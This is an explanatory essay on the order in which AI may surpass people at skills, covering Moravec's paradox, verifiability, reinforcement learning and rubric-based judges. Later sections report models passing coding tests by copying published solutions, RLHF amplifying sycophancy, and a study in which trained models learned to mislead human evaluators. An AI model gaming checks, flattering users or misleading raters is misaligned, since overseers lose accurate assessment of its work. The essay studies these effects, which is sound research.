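Erdil's assumption about data is more doubtful. Machines have far more text than any person reads, but much less experience of handling objects than a person has. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) attributes the paradox largely to a shortage of data, since nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan. The company, which makes AI models for robots, adapted one to household tasks such as using a key, with under nine hours of new data for most tasks. The robots succeeded 52% of the time on average. A standard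 model of images and text, adapted without the earlier robot training, never succeeded.

Prior experience evidently matters a great deal, but the brain may also learn more from the same amount of experience. The roboticist Ken Goldberg told The Robot Report that eight hours of paid human demonstrations yield only eight hours of data, and that collecting 100,000 years' worth would take a long time. People become good with their hands in under 20 years. If robots need 100,000 years of data, people need about 5,000 times less experience, which is the kind of algorithmic advantage Erdil describes.

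### Variation between people as a clue

Nobody can directly measure how strongly natural selection acted on a skill, so Erdil proposes using the gap between typical and best performers as a proxy. Strong selection should leave little variation. For example, genes don't make one person's metabolism ten times as efficient as another's, but Erdil thinks they could make one mathematician ten times as productive as another. The wider the gap among people with equal training time, the earlier AI should take over the task.

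The same idea explains why the paradox surprises people. They judge a skill's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else, so chess looks harder than language, and language harder than muscle control. Erdil thinks the true order is the reverse.

Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) noted that driving depends on recognising objects and coordinating movement, which are old skills, but that people seem to vary widely at it. Some of this variation comes from differences in practice, which Erdil's condition of equal training would remove. If much of the variation would remain, the proxy predicts that AI will surpass people at driving early, while the evolutionary theory predicts that this will happen late.

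Surgery could produce the opposite problem. Erdil expects it to resist automation because it requires dexterity, but if the best surgeons are far better than typical ones with the same training, the proxy would predict early automation. Erdil calls the proxy one signal among many and gives no measurements of variation for any job.

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, applied the theory to over 19,000 work tasks listed by the US Department of Labor. Three AI models rated each task from 0 to 2 on four factors:

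- how much people's performance varies
- how much training data exists
- how far the task depends on know-how that is hard to put into words
- how large an algorithmic advantage the brain has

Schaal weighted the factors equally. Management, technical and scientific occupations ranked as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. This closely matches Erdil's own list, but the agreement is weak evidence because Schaal built the index from Erdil's theory. The instructions to the models also used debugging software as an example of a task with plenty of data. Schaal compared the results with other exposure indices and with wages, but not with a record of which tasks AI had taken over.

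### Erdil's predictions after two years

Erdil's 2024 essay predicts an order without dates. By December 2026, the parts that can be scored look right.

| Work | Erdil's prediction | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract parts of mathematics and science | Early | AI has solved famous open problems and matches experts at physics calculations | Right for mathematics, partly right for science |
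| Software engineering | Early | The newest models complete programming tasks too long for METR to measure reliably | Right for clearly specified tasks |
| Novels, music and digital art | Early | No agreed test | Open |
| Remote parts of senior management | Early, mostly as help for managers | No good comparison with managers | Open |
| Car repair and plumbing | Later | Robots still have trouble with ordinary household tasks | Right so far |
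| Surgery | Later | No sign that AI overtook surgeons before mathematicians | Right so far, on thin evidence |

Some of these successes required little foresight. By December 2024, AI had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and outscored experts on graduate-level science questions. Even without considering evolution, anyone extrapolating from those results would have predicted that AI would surpass humans at mathematics before plumbing.

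Erdil made a bolder prediction about scientific research in the 2025 follow-up. An influential study had treated a need for scientific skill as a sign that a task would be hard for language models. Erdil argued the opposite, since people have no highly efficient algorithms for scientific reasoning. The physics and mathematics results of 2026 support Erdil, at least for the parts of research that consist of calculation and proof.

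The management prediction is harder to test. Erdil expects law and custom to keep people in senior posts, and a shortage of data to hold AI back, so AI's effect would appear as more productive managers. But a company could become more productive for many other reasons. Erdil's prediction about teachers and pharmacists is more distinctive. They generally work in person, but Erdil does not expect this to protect them the way dexterity protects plumbers.

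Office work fits the theory less well. It is too recent for evolution to have prepared us for it, so the theory implies that AI should master it early. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested AI agents on 108 long computer tasks, such as preparing an expenses claim from emails, bank records and company rules. The best agent completed only 20.6% of the tasks in June 2026, though stronger models have come out since.

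Agents scored lowest when they had to work out unstated information, keep track of many items, reconcile conflicting sources or respond to changes during the task, so basic perception wasn't the main obstacle either. Erdil could reply that models have had little training data for long office tasks. That may be true, but then the explanation is a shortage of data rather than evolution.

### Narayanan's objections

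In *OSWorld 2.0*, office tasks that would take people longer were also harder for AI. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that people would finish in under 45 minutes, and none of those that would take more than 163 minutes. This contradicts the popular version of Moravec's paradox, which holds that tasks hard for people are easy for AI, and the reverse. Erdil does not hold this view either, and expects human and machine difficulty to be related after accounting for evolution.

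The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan goes further, arguing in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026) that the paradox has no predictive power and that nobody has tested it. A test would need a fair sample of tasks and a measure of how hard each is for people and for AI. Researchers have instead drawn on the tasks that interest them.

Narayanan divides tasks into four groups. Many are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, and programmers solve them without comment. Many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or identifying hit songs. Researchers mostly ignore these two groups. They pay attention to tasks that are easy only for people, such as playing football, because those show what machines still lack. They also work on tasks that are easy only for machines, such as searching the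 web, because automating them makes people more productive.

Suppose 100 tasks are easy for both people and AI, 100 are hard for both, 100 are easy only for people, and 100 are easy only for AI. Across all 400, how hard a task is for people doesn't predict how hard it is for AI. But if researchers leave out the first two groups because they seem dull, the remaining 200 tasks all fit the paradox.

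His second objection is to the evolutionary explanation. Moravec based his idea that reasoning is easy for machines on 1970s programs that followed explicit rules, for example to plan how to stack blocks. Such programs work in closed domains like chess, where the rules are complete, but fail in open-ended ones, where reasoning requires common sense. Yet common sense is supposed to be one of the old skills that are hard for machines. Narayanan suggests that reasoning may not be a separate skill and may depend on abilities that animal brains developed over hundreds of millions of years.

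He proposes other limits on machine reasoning that are unrelated to biology. A chess program gets immediate and accurate feedback on millions of games, but there is no way to grade millions of legal arguments as quickly and accurately. Gaps in medical knowledge may limit how well machines can reason about medicine.

Narayanan also cites computer vision, which people used as an example of the paradox until AI's ability to recognise objects rose sharply around 2012 and 2013. The main scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book, but researchers had only recently begun to train networks on graphics processors. Narayanan warns that a similar breakthrough could come in robotics, so the paradox gives false comfort to people who think manual jobs are safe. He also thinks the paradox encourages exaggerated fears of superhuman reasoning. He would rather society adapt to capabilities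 as they arrive, since new technology spreads slowly.

These objections badly damage the popular version, but Erdil's version can answer some of them. Erdil compares skills by their evolutionary history and the available data rather than by how hard they feel. People are bad at predicting stock prices, so the brain has no evolved advantage there for a machine to overcome. Judging brightness is an old skill, but it is so simple that it leaves little to improve, and Erdil's argument applies only where a better design was possible.

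Erdil also picked the examples, so the sampling problem remains. Schaal's list of tasks would be a better starting point, since the Department of Labor compiled it to describe American jobs, not to illustrate a theory of AI. Researchers could draw tasks from it at random, predict the order in which AI will surpass workers at them, and then compare AI with workers on each one.

The mathematics results of 2026 weaken Narayanan's suggestion that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth. They also show that a system can do such reasoning without being able to move like an animal. They don't show that reasoning is independent of common sense, because language models may pick it up from human writing. The results are also consistent with Narayanan's distinction between closed and open-ended domains, since mathematics has fixed rules.

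Vision is the most difficult case for Erdil's theory. Sight is far older than mathematics, but AI matched a trained person at sorting photographs about ten years before it reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. The theory can accommodate this, since plentiful data and computing power can make up for a worse algorithm, and sorting photographs is only a small part of seeing. But Erdil doesn't say how much data offsets how much evolution. So while the theory can explain why people have a large advantage at handling objects, it can't predict how long that advantage will last, or give a firm order for two skills when one is older and the other has less data.

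### Evolutionary pressure and training pressure

Evolution affects how good people are at a skill, and training affects how quickly AI improves at it, so when AI overtakes people depends on both. Suppose people score 80 on an old skill and 20 on a new one, and AI starts from zero on each. If training adds 10 points a year on the old skill and 1 point a year on the new one, AI takes 8 years to catch up on the old skill and 20 on the new one, even though people started further ahead on the old one.

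In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects language models to have more uneven abilities than animals because the pressures on them are narrower. Animals evolved in a dangerous physical and social world, where failing at almost any task could mean death. Language models are under pressure to imitate text, to solve chosen sets of problems and, increasingly, to keep users coming back. A model does not die if it miscounts the letters in a word, so nothing forces it to be competent at everything.

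The two pressures often favour the same order, and the cases where they don't are the most useful for telling the theories apart.

| Skill | Prediction from evolution | Prediction from training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Early, because the skill is new | Early, because a program can check proofs | Early |
| Plumbing | Late, because it needs old skills | Late, because data on physical work is scarce | Not yet |
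| Sorting photographs | Late, because sight is old | Early, because there are many labelled images | Early |
| Running a large company | Early, because the skill is new | Late, because results are slow and hard to grade | Unclear |

AI's most impressive success on record is in mathematics, but both theories predicted it, so it doesn't show which is better. The results on photographs favour the training theory. Results in management could favour either theory, if someone found a fair way to compare AI with executives.

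Evolutionary age and training pressure may also give different predictions for persuasion. Moravec placed social interaction among the last skills AI would master, and people may have evolved some resistance to being persuaded. But training on human approval could push AI to become persuasive early.

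## Why might skills with checkable results come first?

If training decides the order in which AI surpasses people, skills that are easier to train should come first. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to the task's verifiability, meaning how easily, quickly and reliably someone can check a result. Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

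Many tasks take much longer to do than to check. A sudoku may take half an hour to solve, but checking the solution is quick. A team of engineers would need years to write the code behind Instagram, but any user can quickly tell whether the site works. Preparation can make checking even easier. An examiner with an answer key can easily mark a competition problem, and a computer with a good set of tests can check a program that would take a person hours to read.

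Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on. The table applies them to three kinds of work.

| Condition | Competition mathematics with an answer key | Software with a set of tests | Legal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good result is | Yes | Mostly | Lawyers may disagree |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | Usually | Hours, or years if the matter reaches court |
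| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes | Only with many lawyers |
| The check tracks quality closely | Yes for the answer, less so for the reasoning | Only as well as the tests do | Convincing advice may pass for correct advice |
| The check grades by degrees | Only as an average over many problems | Partly, by the number of tests passed | Yes, if someone writes a marking scheme |

According to Wei, when these conditions hold, developers can adjust a model's weights many times and base each adjustment on a lot of information. His favourite example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that works by elaborate guess-and-check. It handles problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. A computer can immediately measure any proposed arrangement and rank it against the others, so the problem meets all five conditions. In 2025 Wei expected AI to solve every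 solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

### How a model learns from checked answers

When a model trains on checkable rewards, it attempts the same problem several times, and the training program compares the attempts. Suppose the problem comes from a mathematics competition and the answer is 204.

1. The model writes eight solutions. They differ because it picks each token partly at random.
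2. A program compares each final answer with the key and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Two solutions pass, so the average score is 0.25.
3. The program subtracts the average from each score. Each pass gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each failure gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.
4. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights. It makes the text of the two passing solutions more likely, with a strength of 0.75, and the text of the six failures less likely, with a strength of 0.25.

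Training then repeats these steps on many thousands more problems. DeepSeek introduced this comparison within a group, and *OR Else* (2026) describes how it removes the need for a second network to estimate how well the model should have done. The result depends heavily on how many attempts pass.

| Passes out of 8 | Average score | Push on each pass | Push on each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None to push | 0 |
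| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | None to push |

If no attempt passes, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all eight pass.

The standard version also divides each push by the standard deviation of the scores, as in the formula in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). With two passes in eight, the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the pushes become +1.73 and −0.58. With one pass in eight, the single pass gets a push of +2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this division gives extra weight to problems the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

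Training rewards or penalizes every token in a solution equally. If a solution starts with an excellent idea but fails because of an arithmetic error, training makes the idea less likely too. This does little harm over many problems, as long as good ideas appear more often in solutions that pass than in those that fail.

Reinforcement learning needs some early successes to build on. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of an early reasoning model, attributes these to pretraining. The model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning then strengthened the good ones.

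Chris Barber and JS Denain, writing for Epoch AI, asked 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that sell them training tasks how often a model must succeed at a task to learn from it. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% pass rate, eight attempts include at least one success about 15% of the time, and 64 attempts do about 73% of the time. One person would discard a task and move on to harder ones once the pass rate reached about 70%.

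So this kind of training needs more than a good checker. The model must already solve the tasks occasionally, or someone must supply easier tasks leading up to them. Wei's law, which covers tasks that are "possible to solve", does not include this condition.

### Self-play in Go

Go shows what training can achieve when nearly every condition is favourable. In 2017 Google DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with random moves and learned by playing millions of games against itself, with no human games to copy. After three days of training it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

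AlphaGo Zero's training differed in detail from the eight-attempt method. Before each move the program searched ahead, and its network learned to predict the moves that the search favoured and the eventual winner. But the reward came from an equally simple source, the rules of Go, which determine the winner without error in a fraction of a second, on as many machines as the developer can afford. Although each game is only won or lost, the win rate over thousands of games gives a graded measure of success.

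Self-play also provides an evenly matched opponent, an advantage missing from Wei's list. A beginner who played only the world champion would lose every game and learn nothing from the results. A program playing against itself wins about half the time, however strong it becomes, so each win or loss carries a full bit of information, compared with 0.81 bits at a 25% pass rate and 0.14 bits at 2%. Self-play also provides unlimited practice, and because the program isn't imitating people, its progress need not slow when it reaches their level.

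A program that wins more games of Go is better at Go by definition, so Goodhart's law barely applies. Among the skills of language models, formal mathematics is the most similar to Go in this respect. A proof checker such as Lean verifies proofs about as reliably as the rules of Go determine a winner, but developers still have to find or generate problems of the right difficulty. Programming is less similar to Go, because tests cover only part of what makes software good.

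### Where the laboratories spend

Developers increased pretraining about a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and have since moved much of their effort to reinforcement learning. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis, wrote in January that major gains in ability were coming from increased computing power for reinforcement learning. A month later, Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, a data supplier to Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple, was working mostly on reinforcement learning.

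*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) documents one complete training process in which reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million hours of processor time, or 17% of the total. The share can be much larger. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* describes a programming model that the company trained with 20 times as much reinforcement learning as its predecessor. All the training after pretraining used more computing power than the original pretraining.

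These totals don't show which skills the training targeted. Purchases of training environments give a better idea. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a travel website, where a model can act and a grader can score the outcome. Barber and Denain describe a copy of Airbnb in which the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for given dates. In another, the model must fix a program so that its failing tests pass.

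A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, according to Barber and Denain's interviewees, and a simple copy of a website about $20,000. A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Anthropic was spending far less at the time. In *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, the investment firm Wing VC put the figure at tens of millions of dollars a year and expected laboratories' total spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even $1 billion would be small next to OpenAI's projected spending on research computing in 2026, which Barber and Denain put at roughly $19 billion.

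The first training environments were for mathematics and programming, and these remained the most common. Demand then spread to office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One founder expected this field to "explode" because AI labs look for work that is valuable and quantifiable. Mathematics' share of environments may have been shrinking.

Laboratories also pay for expert judgement. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write and grade training material, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) lists advertised rates of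 up to $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, $170 for condensed-matter physicists and $120 for software engineers. InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) found that financial advisers could earn $90 to $150 for checking how a model builds portfolios and plans retirements.

The market extends to China. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays an estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, though the figure covers much more than environments. Buyers have become more careful. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the industry, describes laboratories that now measure the return on each purchase and blacklist suppliers of poor data.

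AI benchmarks show where someone has worked out how to grade AI, though they are not training data. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that 208 of 923 occupations have a task with at least five benchmark questions. These include 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations and 5 of 7 legal ones, but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations and 9 of 62 in education.

Money is a poor measure of optimisation pressure. An arithmetic checker costs almost nothing to run, while a lawyer costs $400 an hour, so a laboratory could spend more on law and still train its model far harder on mathematics.

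### The cost of automating and the cost of verifying

Economists have their own version of the idea, which deals with use more than training. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare what it costs to have AI do a task with what it costs a person to verify the result. In slightly simplified notation, their two equations are

cost to automate = H / (K × (A + P))

cost to verify = w × t / S.

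In the first, H stands for the task's complexity, K for computing power, A for public knowledge and P for a company's private knowledge. In the second, w is an expert's wage, S is the expert's experience, and t is how long it takes to find out whether a result is good. A compiler reveals a coding error in milliseconds, but it may take years to find out whether a start-up investment was good.

A business gains from automating a task when automation costs less than the wage of the person who would do it. It can afford to verify the work when verification costs less than it is willing to pay for safety. Together, these two conditions give four zones, and the examples here are only illustrations of them.

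| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | A short program |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Advice on a 30-year investment |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Setting a company's long-term strategy |

Experts can check work faster but still cost more. If a junior lawyer at $50 an hour needs four hours to check a contract and a senior lawyer at $400 an hour needs one, the junior's check costs $200 and the senior's costs $400. Catalini and colleagues expect computing power to keep making automation cheaper while people's limited time keeps verification expensive, so the runaway-risk zone should grow.

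Under Wei's law, AI should be slow to master tasks that are hard to check, but under their economic model it may take over those tasks anyway, and people may not know whether it does them well. The contrast is not complete, because H depends partly on how much one would have to measure to solve the task. But if AI did surpass people at a task too hard to check, no benchmark would record it, and the benchmark results would seem to confirm Wei's law.

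### Does pressure follow expected success?

Wei's main evidence has the same sampling problem that Narayanan found in Moravec's paradox. Wei observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them, but he also observes that a benchmark that is hard to verify would struggle to become popular. A list of solved benchmarks would therefore consist mostly of checkable tasks even if checkability made no difference to training. For a fairer test, researchers would include skills that are hard to grade and pay experts to measure them.

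Folding laundry fits the law poorly. Anyone can see in a second whether a shirt is folded, yet robots have improved at household tasks more slowly than AI has at mathematics. Wei attributes the faster progress in the digital world to speed of iteration, and a robot needs time and a physical shirt for every attempt. That explanation is reasonable, but it adds to his list the condition that attempts, like checks, must be quick and use few resources.

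A more serious objection is that developers choose which skills to train. If they train hardest on skills that models already show promise in, models would probably have surpassed people at those skills early anyway, and the order would reflect developers' good guesses as much as the effect of training.

Some evidence supports this, most of it indirectly. Barber and Denain mention proven gains from training on code as one reason demand for coding tasks stayed high. Developers also select tasks for likely success within a single training run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from such training, advises dropping tasks with pass rates near 0% or 100% before starting. The method in *Beyond Solvability* (2026) briefly trains a model on 512 tasks from a pool of 17,398, uses the results to estimate how much the model can learn from each task in the pool, and then presents the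 more promising tasks more often.

Mathematics and code are prominent in pretraining too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on DeepSeek's later models, names them as core components of the pretraining data. A model that programs well after reinforcement learning may therefore owe some of that skill to pretraining on so much code, and its final performance doesn't show how much came from each stage.

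Evidence from Cursor's model comes closer to separating the effect of training pressure from a skill's prospects for improvement. The company kept the same pretrained model and increased only the later training. Scores rose on a set of real coding problems, most of all on the hard ones. Although the benchmark was Cursor's own, this is good evidence that more training pressure improves programming skill. It doesn't show that the same pressure would have worked on a skill that was less likely to improve.

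Some training pressure has gone to skills AI was weak in. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on the people who train AI, describes a worry in the industry that progress would level off because chatbots sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception, since a computer can test whether code runs. To fix the weakness in other fields, laboratories paid billions of dollars for professionals to define good work there, though they surely expected some return as well.

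A clean experiment would randomly divide training among several skills at which one model starts equally weak. Office work allows a rough version of this test because laboratories began buying many training environments for it before agents were good at it, as the low scores in *OSWorld 2.0* show. If agents now improve faster at office work than at equally hard skills that laboratories have neglected, the extra training is a likely cause.

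### When checking is harder than producing

Wei himself names exceptions to the rule that checking is easier than doing the task. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every factual statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

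Checking is hardest when someone must show that a fault is absent. If a security expert points to a hole in a program, a colleague can usually confirm it quickly by trying to exploit it, but to confirm that the program has no holes, the colleague would have to rule out every possible attack. Much professional work has this form. For example, a client wants a contract with no harmful clauses, and finding one is much easier than proving that none remain.

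Even programming, which supporters of the law treat as a model case, has unreliable checks. 虎嗅网 reports that 59.4% of 138 audited tasks in SWE-bench Verified, once a leading test of AI programming, had substantial faults. Barber and Denain's interviewees described models that found a published solution online or looked up the later, corrected version of the code they were supposed to repair. One interviewee pointed out that programs that pass the same tests can differ greatly in the quality of their design.

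AI has advanced quickly at programming despite imperfect tests, so training can evidently tolerate some errors in them. If tests reject some correct programs at random, correct programs still pass more often than incorrect ones, so training still improves the model, only more slowly. A test that a model can pass by copying the answer is more harmful, because rewarding copied answers makes the model more likely to copy.

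### Written scoring guides and AI judges

Developers can also make a skill easier to check. For a task with no answer key, an expert writes a scoring guide, or rubric, that lists what a good answer should contain. A second AI model, called the judge, marks each attempt against the rubric.

Writing a guide is slow. 凤凰网 describes a writer who joined several hundred people on a Mercor project. They wrote requests that users might make, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each set took several hours. But a laboratory can reuse a guide any number of times. If a model writes 16 answers to each of 20,000 requests, there are 320,000 answers to grade. At five minutes per answer, grading them by hand would take almost 27,000 hours and cost about $2.7 million at $100 an hour.

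Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested this approach in medicine and science. An AI model wrote guides with 7 to 20 items for about 20,000 requests in each field, based on reference answers. In one version, the judge decided whether an answer met each item, and the score was

(total weight of the items met) / (total weight of all items),

with a weight of 1 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. Suppose a guide for reviewing a contract has three items: noticing that the client's liability is unlimited (essential), proposing better wording (important) and writing plainly (optional). An answer that meets the first and third scores 1.3 / 2 = 0.65. An answer that misses the unlimited liability but meets the other two still scores 0.5, which is generous for advice that could ruin the client.

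Fixed weights did turn out to be brittle. The researchers got better results when the judge read the whole guide and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. Compared with a judge that had no guide, this produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with marking schemes by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA Diamond's science questions.

A follow-up experiment on 1,000 HealthBench conversations shows where the improvement came from.

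| What the training used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate, with no reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| A judge alone | 23.9% |
| A judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A judge with an AI-written guide, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A judge with a guide written by people | 34.8% |
| A judge with an AI-written guide, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

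Giving the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a marking guide added another 4.2. The researchers write that even their weakest guide "significantly surpasses" the reference answer alone, but the difference is 0.3 points. Most of the benefit seems to come from telling the judge, in any form, what a good answer is. Guides written by people did no better than guides an AI wrote from a reference answer, so laboratories may need experts more to write reference answers than to write marking guides.

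The medical scores call for some caution because Gunjal and colleagues used the same small model, GPT-4o mini, as the judge in both training and the main tests. Their model may partly have learned to give answers that this judge scores highly. The GPQA result doesn't have this problem because its questions are multiple choice, but the gain there was much smaller. The model they trained was also small, and its best medical score was only a little over a third of the available marks.

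By 2026, developers of leading open models were using the method in training. DeepSeek scores tasks that are easy to verify with fixed rules and test cases, and the rest with scoring guides and an AI judge. The judge is the model being trained, which is trained to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek reports that this makes scoring more robust and requires few human ratings. *DeepSeek-V4* also describes training more than ten specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming, then teaching one model to reproduce what each does.

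A model that marks its own answers could miss its own errors. If it lacks information about a dangerous drug interaction, it may leave the interaction out of its answer and then fail to mark the answer down for the omission. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence when the two share blind spots. A marking guide would catch the omission only if its author had thought to list the interaction.

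Guides are also useful in mathematics, where a solution with flawed reasoning can match the answer key by luck. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, covers work that penalizes unsound steps even when the final answer is right. In another study it describes, training that combined checkable rewards for closed problems with guides for open-ended questions did better than training with either alone.

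Laboratories can therefore pay to make some skills easier to verify, so Wei's law can't give a fixed order of skills. It predicts that AI will advance next where experts can agree on a list of what good work contains, which seems more likely for a diagnosis than for an essay. A grading guide built from such a list makes grading fast, easy to repeat and sensitive to degrees of quality. When experts disagree about what good work is, a guide can't settle the question, and developers still depend on asking people which answer they prefer.

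## Does training on human approval make persuasion an early superhuman skill?

When people choose the better of two answers, they pick the one that convinces them, which may not be the correct one. Several writers have concluded that training on human approval must therefore teach models to persuade, that is, to change what people believe or do through communication. If they are right, AI might surpass people at persuasion before it does at most other skills.

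Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, made an early version of the argument in 2021, drawing heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman. She argued that persuasion suits machine learning because a conversation takes only minutes or hours and developers can collect plenty of feedback on it. Carrying out plans over months is much harder to learn, so persuasive AI might arrive years before AI that could do most of a chief executive's job. This could happen without any developer intending it, because a company can ask anyone whether an explanation is convincing but may need an expert to check whether it is correct. Barnes thought the outcome plausible rather than certain, partly because the evidence that existing persuasion techniques work was mixed.

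In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". Lee (2023) asked commentators about this for *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. They disagreed widely, and none of them cited a measurement. One thought some AI had already reached that point, and another saw nothing superhuman in it.

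The LessWrong post, written after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, argues that persuasion is under some of the strongest optimisation pressure in current training, and therefore predicts that AI will surpass everyone at persuasion well before it surpasses people at AI research. Some of the evidence is personal. The author found conversations with GPT-5 hard to stop, and ChatGPT often asked the author to choose between two answers.

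The post combines several kinds of pressure that could have different effects.

| Pressure | Source of the grade | What earns a high grade |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' approval | Paid raters, or a reward model that imitates them | An answer that looks good to a stranger |
| Users' approval and engagement | Customers, through their ratings and continued use | An answer that this particular user likes |
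| Deliberate training to persuade | A change in belief, a sale, or a prediction of either | Moving someone towards a chosen position |

Only deliberate training rewards persuasion itself. Approval and engagement reward it when convincing someone happens to be the easiest way to please them.

### How a reward model comes to favour convincing answers

Developers train a reward model to score answers so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts which one people choose. If people prefer one answer 65% of the time, the standard formula scores it about 0.62 points higher. The gap is the same whether they preferred the answer because it was correct or because it only sounded correct.

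Suppose raters accept a plain, correct answer 80% of the time, and accept a convincing wrong answer whenever they miss the error. Training then favours the wrong answer only if raters catch fewer than 20% of errors. If they catch 10%, for example, they accept the wrong answer 90% of the time.

Assume that raters judge each answer separately, prefer an answer they accept to one they reject, and otherwise choose at random. Assume also that the language model starts out giving the two answers equally often, and that the penalty weight on drifting from that starting point, β, is 0.1. With the usual measure of drift, training then multiplies the odds of the correct answer by e^(lead/β).

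| Errors raters catch | Chance they prefer the correct answer | Correct answer's lead in points | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | +0.62 | 99.8% |
| 30% | 55% | +0.20 | 88% |
| 20% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 10% | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |
| 0% | 40% | −0.41 | 2% |

If raters catch 10% of errors instead of 30%, a fairly small change, the model goes from mostly correct to mostly wrong. Training amplifies a slight preference by reinforcing it repeatedly.

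The same mechanism can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. As Wang and colleagues describe it, raters may prefer answers that affirm their views, the reward model learns this preference, and training amplifies it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical condition under which reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases sycophancy: agreeable answers are over-represented among the high-scoring answers the model could already give. The outcome therefore depends on what the model already tends to say as well as on the raters' bias.

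The 20% threshold in the example applies only if the model can produce the correct answer. When a question is too hard for the model, all its attempts are wrong, and the most convincing one scores highest even if raters catch most errors. The pressure to persuade should therefore be strongest on questions the model can't answer.

### Training that misled the raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on real people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers could reliably check the model's answers against those of readers who had no time limit, and its programs with an average of 34 tests each.

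The researchers trained the models on weaker grades. For the reading task, they used one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two AI models. For the programming task, they accepted a program if it passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people checking programs rely on a few simple tests of their own.

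The researchers then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, who had three minutes to judge each answer. They also hired ten students who knew the programming language, who had ten minutes to judge each program. They paid both groups more for correct judgements.

| Task and training grade | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | Judgements that were mistaken, before and after |
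|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
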